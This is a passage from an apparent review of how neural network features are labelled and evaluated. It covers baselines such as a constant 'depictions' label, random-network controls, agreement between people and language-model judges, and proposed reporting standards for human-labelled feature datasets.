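To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's test items into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets but barely changed on MultiNLI. On the smaller datasets, then, unfamiliar style explains the errors better than difficulty does.

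A model trained on feature descriptions could learn annotators' habits in the same way. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* tested MILAN on held-out neurons, networks, image collections and tasks, but not on held-out annotators. Part of MILAN's score may therefore come from imitating the phrasing of workers who wrote both the training and test descriptions.

### Calling every neuron "depictions"

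The "depictions" result mentioned earlier is the closest case for features. Bai and colleagues compared three labelling methods by how closely their labels resembled the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS. They used 103 neurons from ResNet-152, an image classifier, choosing only those for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They then labelled all 103 neurons "depictions".

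The table shows average similarity on three measures. The models CLIP and MPNet turn a text into a list of numbers, so researchers can compare two texts by the angle between their lists. The last column compares people's descriptions of the same neuron with each other.

| Measure | "depictions" | Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.786 | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.788 |
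| MPNet similarity | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.854 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.848 |

The label "Depictions" beat all three methods on every measure, although it contains no information about any neuron. When the results were broken down by layer, it came first in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were in the fourth and last group of layers, where Describe-and-Dissect won by 0.0005 on CLIP similarity and by 0.006 on BERTScore.

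Most of the gaps are small, and the paper gives no margins of error, so "depictions" may not really be better on CLIP similarity or BERTScore. But a useful score should rate an empty label far below the others, and none of these scores did.

Which of the three methods ranked best also depended on the measure. Describe-and-Dissect came first and CLIP-Dissect last on CLIP similarity and BERTScore, but the two swapped places on MPNet similarity.

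Bai and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they created Describe-and-Dissect. The method did much better in their own crowd ratings than on MILANNOTATIONS, which they advise against using to evaluate labels. They also say CLIP similarity is a better guide than MPNet for labels like theirs, and CLIP similarity is one of the two measures that favour their method. But the label "depictions" also beat Describe-and-Dissect, and anyone can repeat the test because the human descriptions are public.

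They suspect that noise and disagreement among annotators caused the result, but they did not test this. The result rules out similarity to these descriptions as a measure of a label's quality. It doesn't show that the descriptions are inaccurate, since correct descriptions can differ too.

### Why a vague label wins

Suppose each description is a list of numbers with length 1, made of two parts at right angles. One part is common to all descriptions in the dataset, roughly "something visible in a picture", and has length a. The other holds the specific content. If c is the similarity between two people's specific content for the same neuron, the overall similarity of their descriptions is

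a² + (1 − a²)c

A label with only the common part has a similarity of a to every description. It therefore beats a second person's description whenever

c < a ÷ (1 + a)

With a = 0.5, the cutoff for c is one third. If two people's specific content has nothing in common (c = 0), their descriptions have a similarity of 0.25, and the vague label scores higher, at 0.5. If their specific content mostly matches (c = 0.6), their similarity is 0.7, and the vague label scores lower.

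A specific label scores well only if the annotators chose the same specifics. When their descriptions vary widely, a vague label in the middle of them is the safest choice. If "depictions" is close to a purely vague label, the MPNet figures imply that a is about 0.25 and c is about 0.06, which is well below the cutoff of 0.2. This is a rough fit to averages, but it shows how little the annotators agreed on specifics, even for neurons chosen for consistency.

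### Does MILAN agree with people better than they agree with each other?

MILAN's labels were closer to people's descriptions than those descriptions were to each other, according to the BERTScores given earlier from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. But the scores may not be comparable, because the paper doesn't say how it combined the three human descriptions of each unit when scoring MILAN. If it kept the best match, MILAN had three chances on every unit, while a comparison between two people has one. For ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, the human score was 0.21 and MILAN's was 0.35. If a description's similarity to a random person's averages 0.21, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.15, the best of three independent matches would average about 0.34. The difference in method could therefore account for almost the whole gap, but not if the paper averaged the three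 matches.

The figures from Bai and colleagues also cast doubt on MILAN's lead. On their 103 neurons from the same network, MILAN's descriptions matched people's slightly less well than people's matched each other on CLIP similarity and BERTScore, but better on MPNet similarity. However, these neurons were chosen for their consistent descriptions, which raises the agreement among people, so this comparison is flawed too.

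Even a real lead could come from typical wording. MILAN's labels in these tests averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while people's averaged 4.5 words and used about 4,600. This fits the argument about vague labels, which is that a model that learned from scattered descriptions will write shorter labels from a smaller vocabulary.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

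Scores based on activations avoid the problem of scattered wording, but they can mislead in another way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, and on copies with random weights. Some copies were Pythia models before any training. In others, the researchers had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread.

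For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, the researchers replaced the input for every occurrence of a token with fresh noise, and scores fell to about chance.

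That control helps explain the result. In the random networks, a given token always enters as the same numbers, and the random layers scramble these numbers but preserve information about which token it was. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "trainers" in a network that has learned nothing. "The word 'trainers'" would be a correct label for that feature and deserve a high score.

Some labels were wrong. One feature of a random network had the token "Stark" in all three of its top examples, which mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label was about "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". An average score doesn't reveal errors like this.

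Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation on its top examples that falls on token t. H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token. In trained models, H rose in later layers, and some features had both a high H and a high score. In random models, H was generally lower and did not rise in later layers, so the high scores there came mostly from features that respond to only one or a few tokens.

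Earlier results were more reassuring. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and a study of chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. They suggest that board games differ from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, while many language concepts are rare.

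The main reply to such controls is that the scores measure whether a label predicts a feature's activations, which a label can do in any network. They were never meant to show what a network had learned. Heap and colleagues largely accept this, and say they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Their result counts against inferring from accurate feature labels that the network learned those concepts.

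In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. Labels for this SAE's features predicted activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE and 50% for guessing.

This is weaker evidence against SAE labels than it first appears, because directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder, the part of an SAE that decides when each feature is active, could learn freely. The labels may therefore have correctly described activation patterns that the features had learned. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. The scores therefore depend on what the encoder has learned, but they are little help in judging whether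 a feature's direction is meaningful within the language model. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

Language models wrote and judged the labels in both studies. Human raters might have noticed that "Stark" had nothing to do with authority, but they would probably also have rated a feature for the word "trainers" as very clear.

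### Four tests for a feature dataset

These cases suggest four tests researchers could run before trusting a score based on human labels. The tests are adaptations, and only the first has a published result for features.

The simplest test is to give every feature the same label. Researchers should try many candidates, such as "depictions", "objects" and "patterns", choose the one that scores best on half of the features, and report its score on the other half. If the real labels don't score clearly higher than it, the score is unsuitable for judging labels. Among scores that use activations, recall fails this test, as shown earlier, but correlation passes because a label that fits every image can't predict differences in activation.

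A harder test is to shuffle the real labels between features. This keeps the annotators' vocabulary and style and breaks only the link between label and feature. If S is the real score, S₀ is the average over many shuffles and 1 is a perfect score, the part that depends on the link is

(S − S₀) ÷ (1 − S₀)

When two annotators choose labels from a fixed list and only exact matches count, S₀ is the agreement expected by chance, and the formula gives kappa. Shuffling the labels extends the same correction to free text. If shuffled labels scored 0.25, a similarity of 0.35 would fall to 0.13 after correction.

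Shuffling is less informative when many features share a label. In the collection that McCann analysed, a "plural nouns" feature would get the same label 14% of the time, and some label about plural nouns, noun phrases or subjects 27% of the time. These matches raise the shuffled score and make correct labels look less useful than they are. Researchers should therefore report results for common and rare labels separately. They could also swap labels only between features with similar activations, to test whether labels capture fine differences.

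The third test is modeled on the hypothesis-only classifier. A person or program guesses each label without seeing the examples, using only facts such as the network and the layer. These facts help predict the descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS. When AlexNet, an early image classifier, is trained on ImageNet, adjectives make up 24% of the words in descriptions of its first layer and 10% in descriptions of its fifth. For one layer of an image generator, workers used only 69 different words in 288 descriptions. A guesser who knew the layer could probably do better than any single label used for every feature.

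The same idea works for ratings. In the crowd study that Describe-and-Dissect won, each worker chose among four labels for a neuron. Researchers could show a second group the same labels without the images and ask which is probably the best. If Describe-and-Dissect won again, part of its lead would come from how its labels sound.

The last test applies when a model learns from human labels, as MILAN did. Researchers hold out some annotators and score the model only on their labels, then compare the result with a random split of the same size. MILANNOTATIONS has three labels per unit, so they would also have to remove the test units from the training data. Otherwise the model could learn about a unit from the other two workers' labels. A lower score for the held-out annotators could mean that they labeled harder units. Researchers could check this by moving a tenth of those annotators' labels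 into the training data, as in the 2019 study by Geva and colleagues. If the score on the rest rises sharply, the model had been relying on familiar phrasing.

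## Can language models replace human annotators of features?

MILAN needed thousands of human descriptions before it could label anything, but a general-purpose language model needs only a page of instructions and a few dozen examples, much as a person would. Whether such models should replace people depends on how closely their judgements match people's and whether both make the same mistakes.

### How a model writes and scores a label

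The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built has five steps:

1. A program runs text through the network and records where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, it picks 40 activating passages of 32 tokens and marks the active tokens.
3. One model, the explainer, reads the passages and writes a label.
4. A second model, the scorer, reads the label and predicts the feature's activity on other passages.
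5. The program compares these predictions with the real activations.

The predictions usually take one of three forms. Jin and colleagues give an example label about words for round or circular shapes, and one of their test passages describes a buried crater with a "circular structure".

- In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, which here should be high for "circular" and zero elsewhere. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.
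- In detection, the scorer decides only whether the passage activates the feature at all.
- In fuzzing, the program marks some tokens and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right place. A mark on "circular" would be right, and a mark on "kilometer" would be wrong.

A label that names the right words but leaves out their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. They estimate that simulation, the most expensive, costs at least $3,600 per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with $676 for fuzzing and $588 for detection. Even detection would cost about $5,900 for a million features, roughly 30 times their estimate for writing the labels.

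### Prompts contain the same choices as annotation guidelines

Someone still has to choose the examples given to the language model. Paulo and colleagues found that models given only top-activating passages wrote concise, specific labels that failed on weaker activations. Those given passages from the whole activation range wrote labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad.

The prompt also sets the length and form of the answer. Jin and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 30 words. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) labelled the parallel sub-networks that some language models divide their work among. They expected each sub-network to handle several unrelated kinds of text, so they asked for a separate description of each distinct pattern and warned against catch-all phrases such as "technical text". They also let the explainer answer that the examples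 share no specific pattern. Given the same polysemantic feature, a model would probably write one phrase under the first prompt and several under the second.

Scorers also need instructions, and Jin and colleagues told theirs not to interpret labels too specifically. One of their sample passages mentions the "eleventh round" of a 2020 competition, which a lenient reader might accept as a shape, though it isn't one. The human annotators received almost the same advice.

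*SAEVerbalizer* uses an even more lenient rule. A model compares each new label with a reference label and answers "yes" if the two are synonyms, if one is broader than the other, or if they are directly associated. "Animal" would therefore match "dog", although confusing the two is the kind of error that top-activating examples tend to hide.

### How closely do people and models agree?

The closest comparison comes from Paulo and Belrose, who removed the label. In their intruder task, the judge sees four short passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation range, with the active tokens highlighted. The intruder has random tokens highlighted, so the highlighting doesn't identify it.

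The researchers did the task themselves for 56 SAE features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

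Claude also tended to score features lower than the human judges did. This is reassuring because it suggests the model was not finding patterns that people can't see.

Other studies compared judgements of labels:

- For Paulo and colleagues, people rated how well labels fitted about 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully descriptive.
- Jin and colleagues' three annotators wrote their own labels for 30 features, then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate each one. The model did the same with machine-written labels.
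- In *From Input to Output*, two experts rated the explanations of 40 features that a system had already scored.
- Lasy and colleagues had two people and a model judge 150 passages against labels for 25 sub-networks.

| Study | Measure | People and model | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, 81 features | Rank correlation | 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection | Not given |
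| Paulo and Belrose, 56 features | Rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.87 on 40 features |
| Jin and colleagues, 30 features | Correlation | 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 | Not given |
| *From Input to Output*, 40 features | Rank correlation | 0.81 and 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Lasy and colleagues, 150 passages | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.49 |

In the three studies that measured both kinds of agreement, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The weaker figures in the first row may be partly due to the task people were given. Its four-point scale seems to assume that every passage activates the feature. If so, it can't penalise a label for being too broad, whereas detection can.

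The agreement rates in the last row favor the model, but the samples are small, and Lasy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. If people and the model made mistakes independently, those rates would mean that people misjudged about 11% of the passages and the model about 4%.

Models match people less well on questions that people also find difficult. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had people and models grade explanations of circuits, which are groups of network parts that together carry out a task. Agreement between people and models, measured by kappa, was only 0.48 on whether a plan for testing an explanation was sound. Human graders also agreed less with each other on this question, and the researchers left it out of their official results.

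### Why a 97% match can go with a correlation of 0.63

Jin and colleagues' three annotators each made 450 predictions and matched the model on 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of them, yet their scores correlated with the model's at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. The match rate measures agreement on individual predictions, while the correlation measures agreement on which features have better labels.

Suppose ten features have 15 test passages each. The table shows how many passages the model and a person predict correctly. They disagree on one passage for each of features 1, 4, 5 and 8.

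| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Person | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

They match on 146 of 150 predictions, or 97.3%, but the correlation is only 0.67. Every feature scores 13 or more, so a single disagreement can move a feature from the top of the ranking to the middle. If the model's scores had ranged from 6 to 15, the correlation would have been about 0.98 even with four similar disagreements.

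The real scores were similarly crowded near the top, averaging about 0.92 in the main experiments for most types of SAE. Many of the predictions were easy. In the sample task, nine of the 15 passages, including a complaint about Facebook and a list of Asian countries, contain no word for anything round. The 97% match is good evidence that the model can replace people at this task, but weaker evidence that it can tell a good label from a slightly better one.

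A narrow range of scores may also explain why, in *From Input to Output*, a second model's scores correlated less with the original scores than either expert's did. The rank correlation between the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the original judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was 0.65. The experts' sample mixed low, middle and high scores, while GPT-5.6 Sol rescored the finished explanations from the full set of 250 features, most of which had passed.

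### The case for replacement

The strongest argument for replacing human annotators with language models is scale. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 83,000 hours to label a million features. Machine labels also seem to be about as good as human ones by the usual scores. Paulo and colleagues found this when they compared labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a person's, though a model did the scoring.

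Models are also fairly consistent. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 as the scorer, the five types of SAE stayed in the same order by average score. Workers who get tired or skip through a form add random errors that a model may avoid.

However, consistency can hide a bias. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared people and three models as judges of 24 explanations of software failures. About 90% of the models' ratings on brevity were passes, compared with 58% of people's.

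Researchers can test statistically whether replacement is justified for a given task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) do this in *AltRA-Test*, using items that at least three people have labelled. Their program draws a panel of human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. With the default settings, the model passes if disagreement almost certainly rises by less than a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement in the mixed panels must stay above 0.56.

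An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. The new version often needs only about 100 items.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so success on one kind of annotation does not reliably predict success on another.

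They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Crowd workers who checked labels for a vision transformer in *Beyond Top Activations* had a kappa of 0.19, just below that threshold. With agreement this low, researchers would need to improve the human task before testing whether a model could do it.

### Mistakes that people and models share

The replacement test can't detect an error that the model shares with the human annotators. If three annotators and a model all mislabel a plural-noun feature as "politics", the model passes.

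Models may also share biases. In the intruder task, Claude's scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.91 with those of the three other large models, but at 0.84 with the human scores. This gap doesn't prove a shared bias, because the human scores were noisier. With about 15 trials per feature, chance alone moves a typical human score by around 12 percentage points. But the gap is a reason not to count a second model as an independent check.

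In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) found a problem that neither human annotators nor language models would notice in the usual examples. A label such as "Olympic athletes" implies that the feature responds to athletes in any language. Karne tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one to the other without changing the words.

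Karne selected features of the language model Gemma 3 27B whose machine-written labels described a topic and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original translation | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
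|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as Latin script. For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature missed a sentence about a Polish skier only when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data.

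The gap between languages is probably too large, as Karne acknowledges, because the study included only features that worked in both English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The study also counted a feature as active only if it was active on the last token of the sentence. A feature that responded to the skier's name and then switched off would count as a miss, so some misses may not be real failures.

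The study is weak evidence that people would do better. Dropping the requirement that labels describe a topic barely changed the results, so the miss rates mainly reflect the features. A person who saw mostly English examples would probably also write "Olympic athletes" as the label. Evidence from other languages would help, and a model can produce translations more easily than most annotators can.

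### Features defined by their effects

Some features are easier to describe by what they make a network write than by what activates them. The 2026 forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* discusses a feature that Anthropic researchers labelled "say a capital". In the feature's examples, the token after the strongest activation is always part of a capital city's name. An annotator who looks only at the highlighted tokens could easily miss this.

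Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. It activates where such words are likely to come next, so a scorer using a label to predict its activity would first have to predict what the model was about to write. The feature's detection score was only 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

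They therefore proposed a different score for such labels. A program generates two continuations of a prompt, one with the feature strengthened and one without. The score measures how much more probable a model rates the label after reading the altered text than after reading the normal text. The intervention must be equally strong for all features, because a strong enough intervention could make the network repeat a single word, which would be very easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test on average, so some features that look uninterpretable may only have the wrong kind of label.

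*From Input to Output* scores labels by the words a feature promotes. Suppose strengthening a feature raises the network's internal scores for "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 1, and lowers the score for "fierce" by 2. The label "affectionate words" covers all 4 points of the increase, so it scores 1. "Adjectives" covers the same increase but also includes "fierce", whose score fell by 2, so it gets 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

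Human and model annotators both need to see how a feature affects the output. A list of top-activating examples will not show that a feature for trucks promotes "freight" and "sleeper", or that one for the word "alone" promotes "horrible" and "cruel". Both cases come from *From Input to Output*, and their Neuronpedia labels mention only trucks and isolation. A better annotation form would have separate questions about a feature's triggers and its effects. People could also read a normal and an altered continuation, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that fits the label.

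Labels based on what triggers a feature can also be unhelpful for studying a particular task. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) identified features whose activity tracked the quality of summaries. At most 13% of their Neuronpedia labels were related to evaluating summaries, even by a generous keyword count, and many mentioned numbers or code. A small model wrote the labels from the text that activates these features most strongly. They may be accurate for that text, but it is little evidence of what a weaker activation means when the network is judging a summary.

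### What people should still label

The evidence supports letting models label and score every feature while people label a random sample. Researchers should draw the sample without looking at the model's scores, and people should write their labels before they see the model's. The people labeling also need some evidence that the model didn't have, such as near misses, translations and altered continuations. Otherwise the sample will mostly measure how well people and the model agree when given the same examples.

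The sample can then correct the machine's overall result:

corrected pass rate = M + (h − m)

M is the share of all labels that the machine passes, m is the share of the sample that the machine passes, and h is the share of the sample that people pass. Suppose the machine passes 90% of 100,000 labels. In a random sample of 300, it passes 90% and people pass 87%. The corrected rate is 87%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how often people and the machine disagree about individual labels. If they disagree on 5% of the sample, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. The human verdicts alone would give a margin of 3.8 points, and people would need to check about 690 features to reduce it to 2.5. But if people and the machine disagree on 15% of the sample, the margin for the combined estimate grows to 4.4 points, so researchers would do better to use only the human verdicts.

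The forum post proposes sending people only the features whose examples have little in common, but its author has not tested this. It would use human time where models struggle most, and it might reveal concepts that models miss. But because people would see only those features, the overall error rate would remain unknown, and researchers would still need a separate random sample to estimate it.

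In the post's own experiment, a model labelled 40 features from their five strongest examples, and the labels did about as well as chance at identifying the next ten. The author could not tell whether the labels or the automated tests were at fault. People could probably have settled the question in an afternoon by checking a random handful of the same labels against the same passages.

Researchers should repeat the human check when they change the explainer, the scorer or the prompt, or move to a new kind of text. Karne's sentences are a small example. A model wrote the rewordings and translated them, and native speakers checked them. The speakers accepted 96% of the English sentences without changes, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian. Checking only the English would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

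## What should a human-labelled feature dataset record and report?

To repeat a human check of feature labels, other researchers need to know which examples the annotators saw, what instructions they received and how their answers were converted into a score. Papers based on human annotation often leave these details out. Following general standards for documenting datasets would supply some of them, but not everything a reader needs to judge a feature label.

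### What existing standards cover

The best-known standard is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a document describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow a dataset from its original purpose to its long-term maintenance, and several apply directly to feature labels:

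- If the dataset is a sample, how did its creators draw it?
- Who collected the data, and how much did they earn?
- Does the dataset contain errors or other noise?
- Did the creators keep the raw data as well as the processed version?
- Will they correct errors, and how will users find out?

Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, while there is still time to change the plan.

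*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a similar document for language data. A data statement covers the age, native language and relevant training of the annotators and of the people who developed their guidelines, as well as the variety of language in the texts and the reasons for choosing those texts. Knowing that a label such as "Olympic athletes" came from English text gives a reader reason to doubt that it holds in other languages. The full statement accompanies the dataset, and Bender and Friedman want every paper that uses the data to include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

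MILANNOTATIONS would do fairly well on both forms because its creators described the pay, the entry test and the instructions. But these details don't show whether its labels are right. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, meaning that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. Demonstrating this for feature labels requires testing whether the labels describe the features.

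### What papers leave out

Three surveys show how often researchers report basic details about annotation. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which used human annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer texts written by models.

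| Detail | How often papers report it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, labelling scheme or interface, in some form | 60% of datasets | Klie and colleagues |
| Guidelines released | 34% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Guidelines for the task | About 50% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Agreement between annotators | 52% of datasets | Klie and colleagues |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
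| Annotator training | 18% of datasets | Klie and colleagues |
| Annotator training | 19% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Pay | 29% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Estimated error rate | 18% of datasets | Klie and colleagues |

The figures for guidelines differ partly because the surveys counted different things. The 34% is also approximate, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues' human annotators agreed less on whether guidelines were available than on some other questions. In all three surveys, a missing detail doesn't show that the researchers skipped the step. They may, for example, have trained their annotators without reporting it.

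Mei and colleagues checked each paper for 20 details and expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them. The median was 7, and only five papers reported more than 13. The researchers counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it, so useful reporting is probably even rarer.

Klie and colleagues report that 46% of datasets where annotators' labels had to be merged came without a clear account of the method. Without that account, readers of a feature dataset could not tell whether a single label reflects a single meaning or a vote that removed the others.

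Published error rates are often imprecise too. The median estimate was 6%, and the median sample was 200 items. A dataset with those figures could plausibly have a true error rate of about 3% to 9%. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, which would narrow the range to roughly 4% to 8%.

A published error rate should come with the instructions that the checkers followed, because a larger sample doesn't help if the check itself is poor. The team that built TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were wrong. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but chance would rarely move an estimate from 300 items by more than about 3 points. The first check must also have missed errors, applied a looser standard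 or used an unrepresentative sample.

Checklists have not solved the problem of poor reporting. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist that covers annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. Reporting was already getting better before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards, though a comparison over time can't isolate the checklist's effect. More detailed forms exist, such as a 2025 version of the Human Evaluation Data Sheet. But authors fill in such forms themselves, and Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely check the answers.

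Papers tend to report annotation least thoroughly where interpretability researchers most need the details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers describe annotation in less detail when people evaluate a model's output than when they build a dataset. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among studies that use human judgements to validate a model judge, which is also how researchers justify automated scores for feature labels. Both surveys cover language research, and nobody appears to have surveyed feature labelling.

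### A proposed standard

The nine items below are a proposal for feature datasets, to be used alongside a datasheet. No organisation has adopted them, and the costs are estimates.

| Item | What to record | Failure it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of features | The exact model, layer and dictionary version, the selection rule, and the features left out | Claims about all features that rest on an unusual set | Under an hour |
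| Examples shown | The identity, activation and order of every example, including weak and non-activating ones | Labels that are too broad or too narrow | Little to store, but up to twice the reading time |
| Instructions | The full text, sample answers and screenshots, with the date of each revision | A rule in the guidelines that looks like a fact about the network | Almost nothing |
| Annotators | Recruitment, training, languages, pay, time per label and use of chatbots | Rushed or machine-written labels, and gaps in specialist knowledge | A short survey, and care with privacy |
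| Separate answers | Each person's answer before merging, under an anonymous ID, and the merging rule | Polysemantic features that seem to have one meaning | Pay for at least one more annotator per feature |
| Permitted answers | Whether people could give several labels or answer "no clear meaning", and how often they did | Patterns that people invent because the form requires one | A few seconds per label |
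| Confidence and notes | A confidence rating and an optional comment for each label | Exceptions that a three-word label leaves out | About ten seconds per label |
| Prediction test | How well people can use the label to predict activations on new inputs | Labels that fit only the examples shown | About $0.72 per label for images |
| Baselines | Scores for shuffled labels, for one label given to every feature, and for the other controls described earlier | Good scores that don't depend on the labels | From nothing to the price of a second prediction test |

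Most of these items are files or numbers that a reader can inspect, which makes them more reliable than a form on which the authors tick "instructions provided".

A dataset should record the exact location of each feature, because features with the same label can come from different parts of a model. In the collection that McCann reanalysed, the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 layers and four kinds of model component. A dataset should also include a field for notes. McCann could count how often annotators qualified their labels only because the collection had one.

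Information about annotators can identify them, especially in a small team. Bender and Friedman suggest asking permission to publish it and giving ranges instead of exact values. For a group of three, a description such as "two doctoral students and one postdoc, all fluent in English" is usually enough.

Workers in a hurry may choose "no clear meaning" because it is the quickest answer. Researchers can check for this with the final-layer neurons suggested earlier for awarding bonuses, since a worker who finds no clear meaning in the "tiger" neuron probably isn't trying.

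Allowing annotators to leave features unlabelled affects the average score. Suppose people label 400 of 500 features, and those labels have an average correlation of 0.30 with activations on new images. If the 100 unlabelled features count as zero, the average is 0.24. Researchers should report both figures, because a team that reported only the first could raise its score by leaving difficult features unlabelled.

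A later paper that reuses the labels could then describe them in a short statement modelled on Bender and Friedman's:

> Two crowd workers labelled each of 500 features sampled at random from one layer's dictionary. They saw 20 images per feature: 12 from across its activation range, four near misses and four random images. They could give several labels or none. 100 features received no label. For the other 400, labels predicted activations on new images with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.02 for shuffled labels.

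### A plan for 500 features

The following plan applies the standard to features of an image network, because the available price for a prediction test is for tests with images. Researchers first split the probing images into one half for labelling and one for testing. They then draw 550 features at random and set aside 50 for a pilot.

1. **Pilot.** The researchers randomly assign 20 workers to two sets of instructions. One requests a single short description of what the images share. The other requests every pattern that appears in at least three images. Each worker labels ten features, so each of the 50 features gets two answers under each set.
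2. **Free labelling.** Two workers describe each of the 500 remaining features in their own words, using the better instructions.
3. **Merging.** Two researchers turn the 1,000 descriptions into a list, following the open-then-closed procedure of Kuwajima and colleagues, and keep the original wording beside each entry.
4. **Relabelling.** Two new workers per feature choose as many labels from the list as they need, or answer "none of these" or "no clear meaning".
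5. **Prediction check.** Other workers see a label and images from the second half of the collection, and select the images that fit. The researchers compare their choices with the feature's activations.

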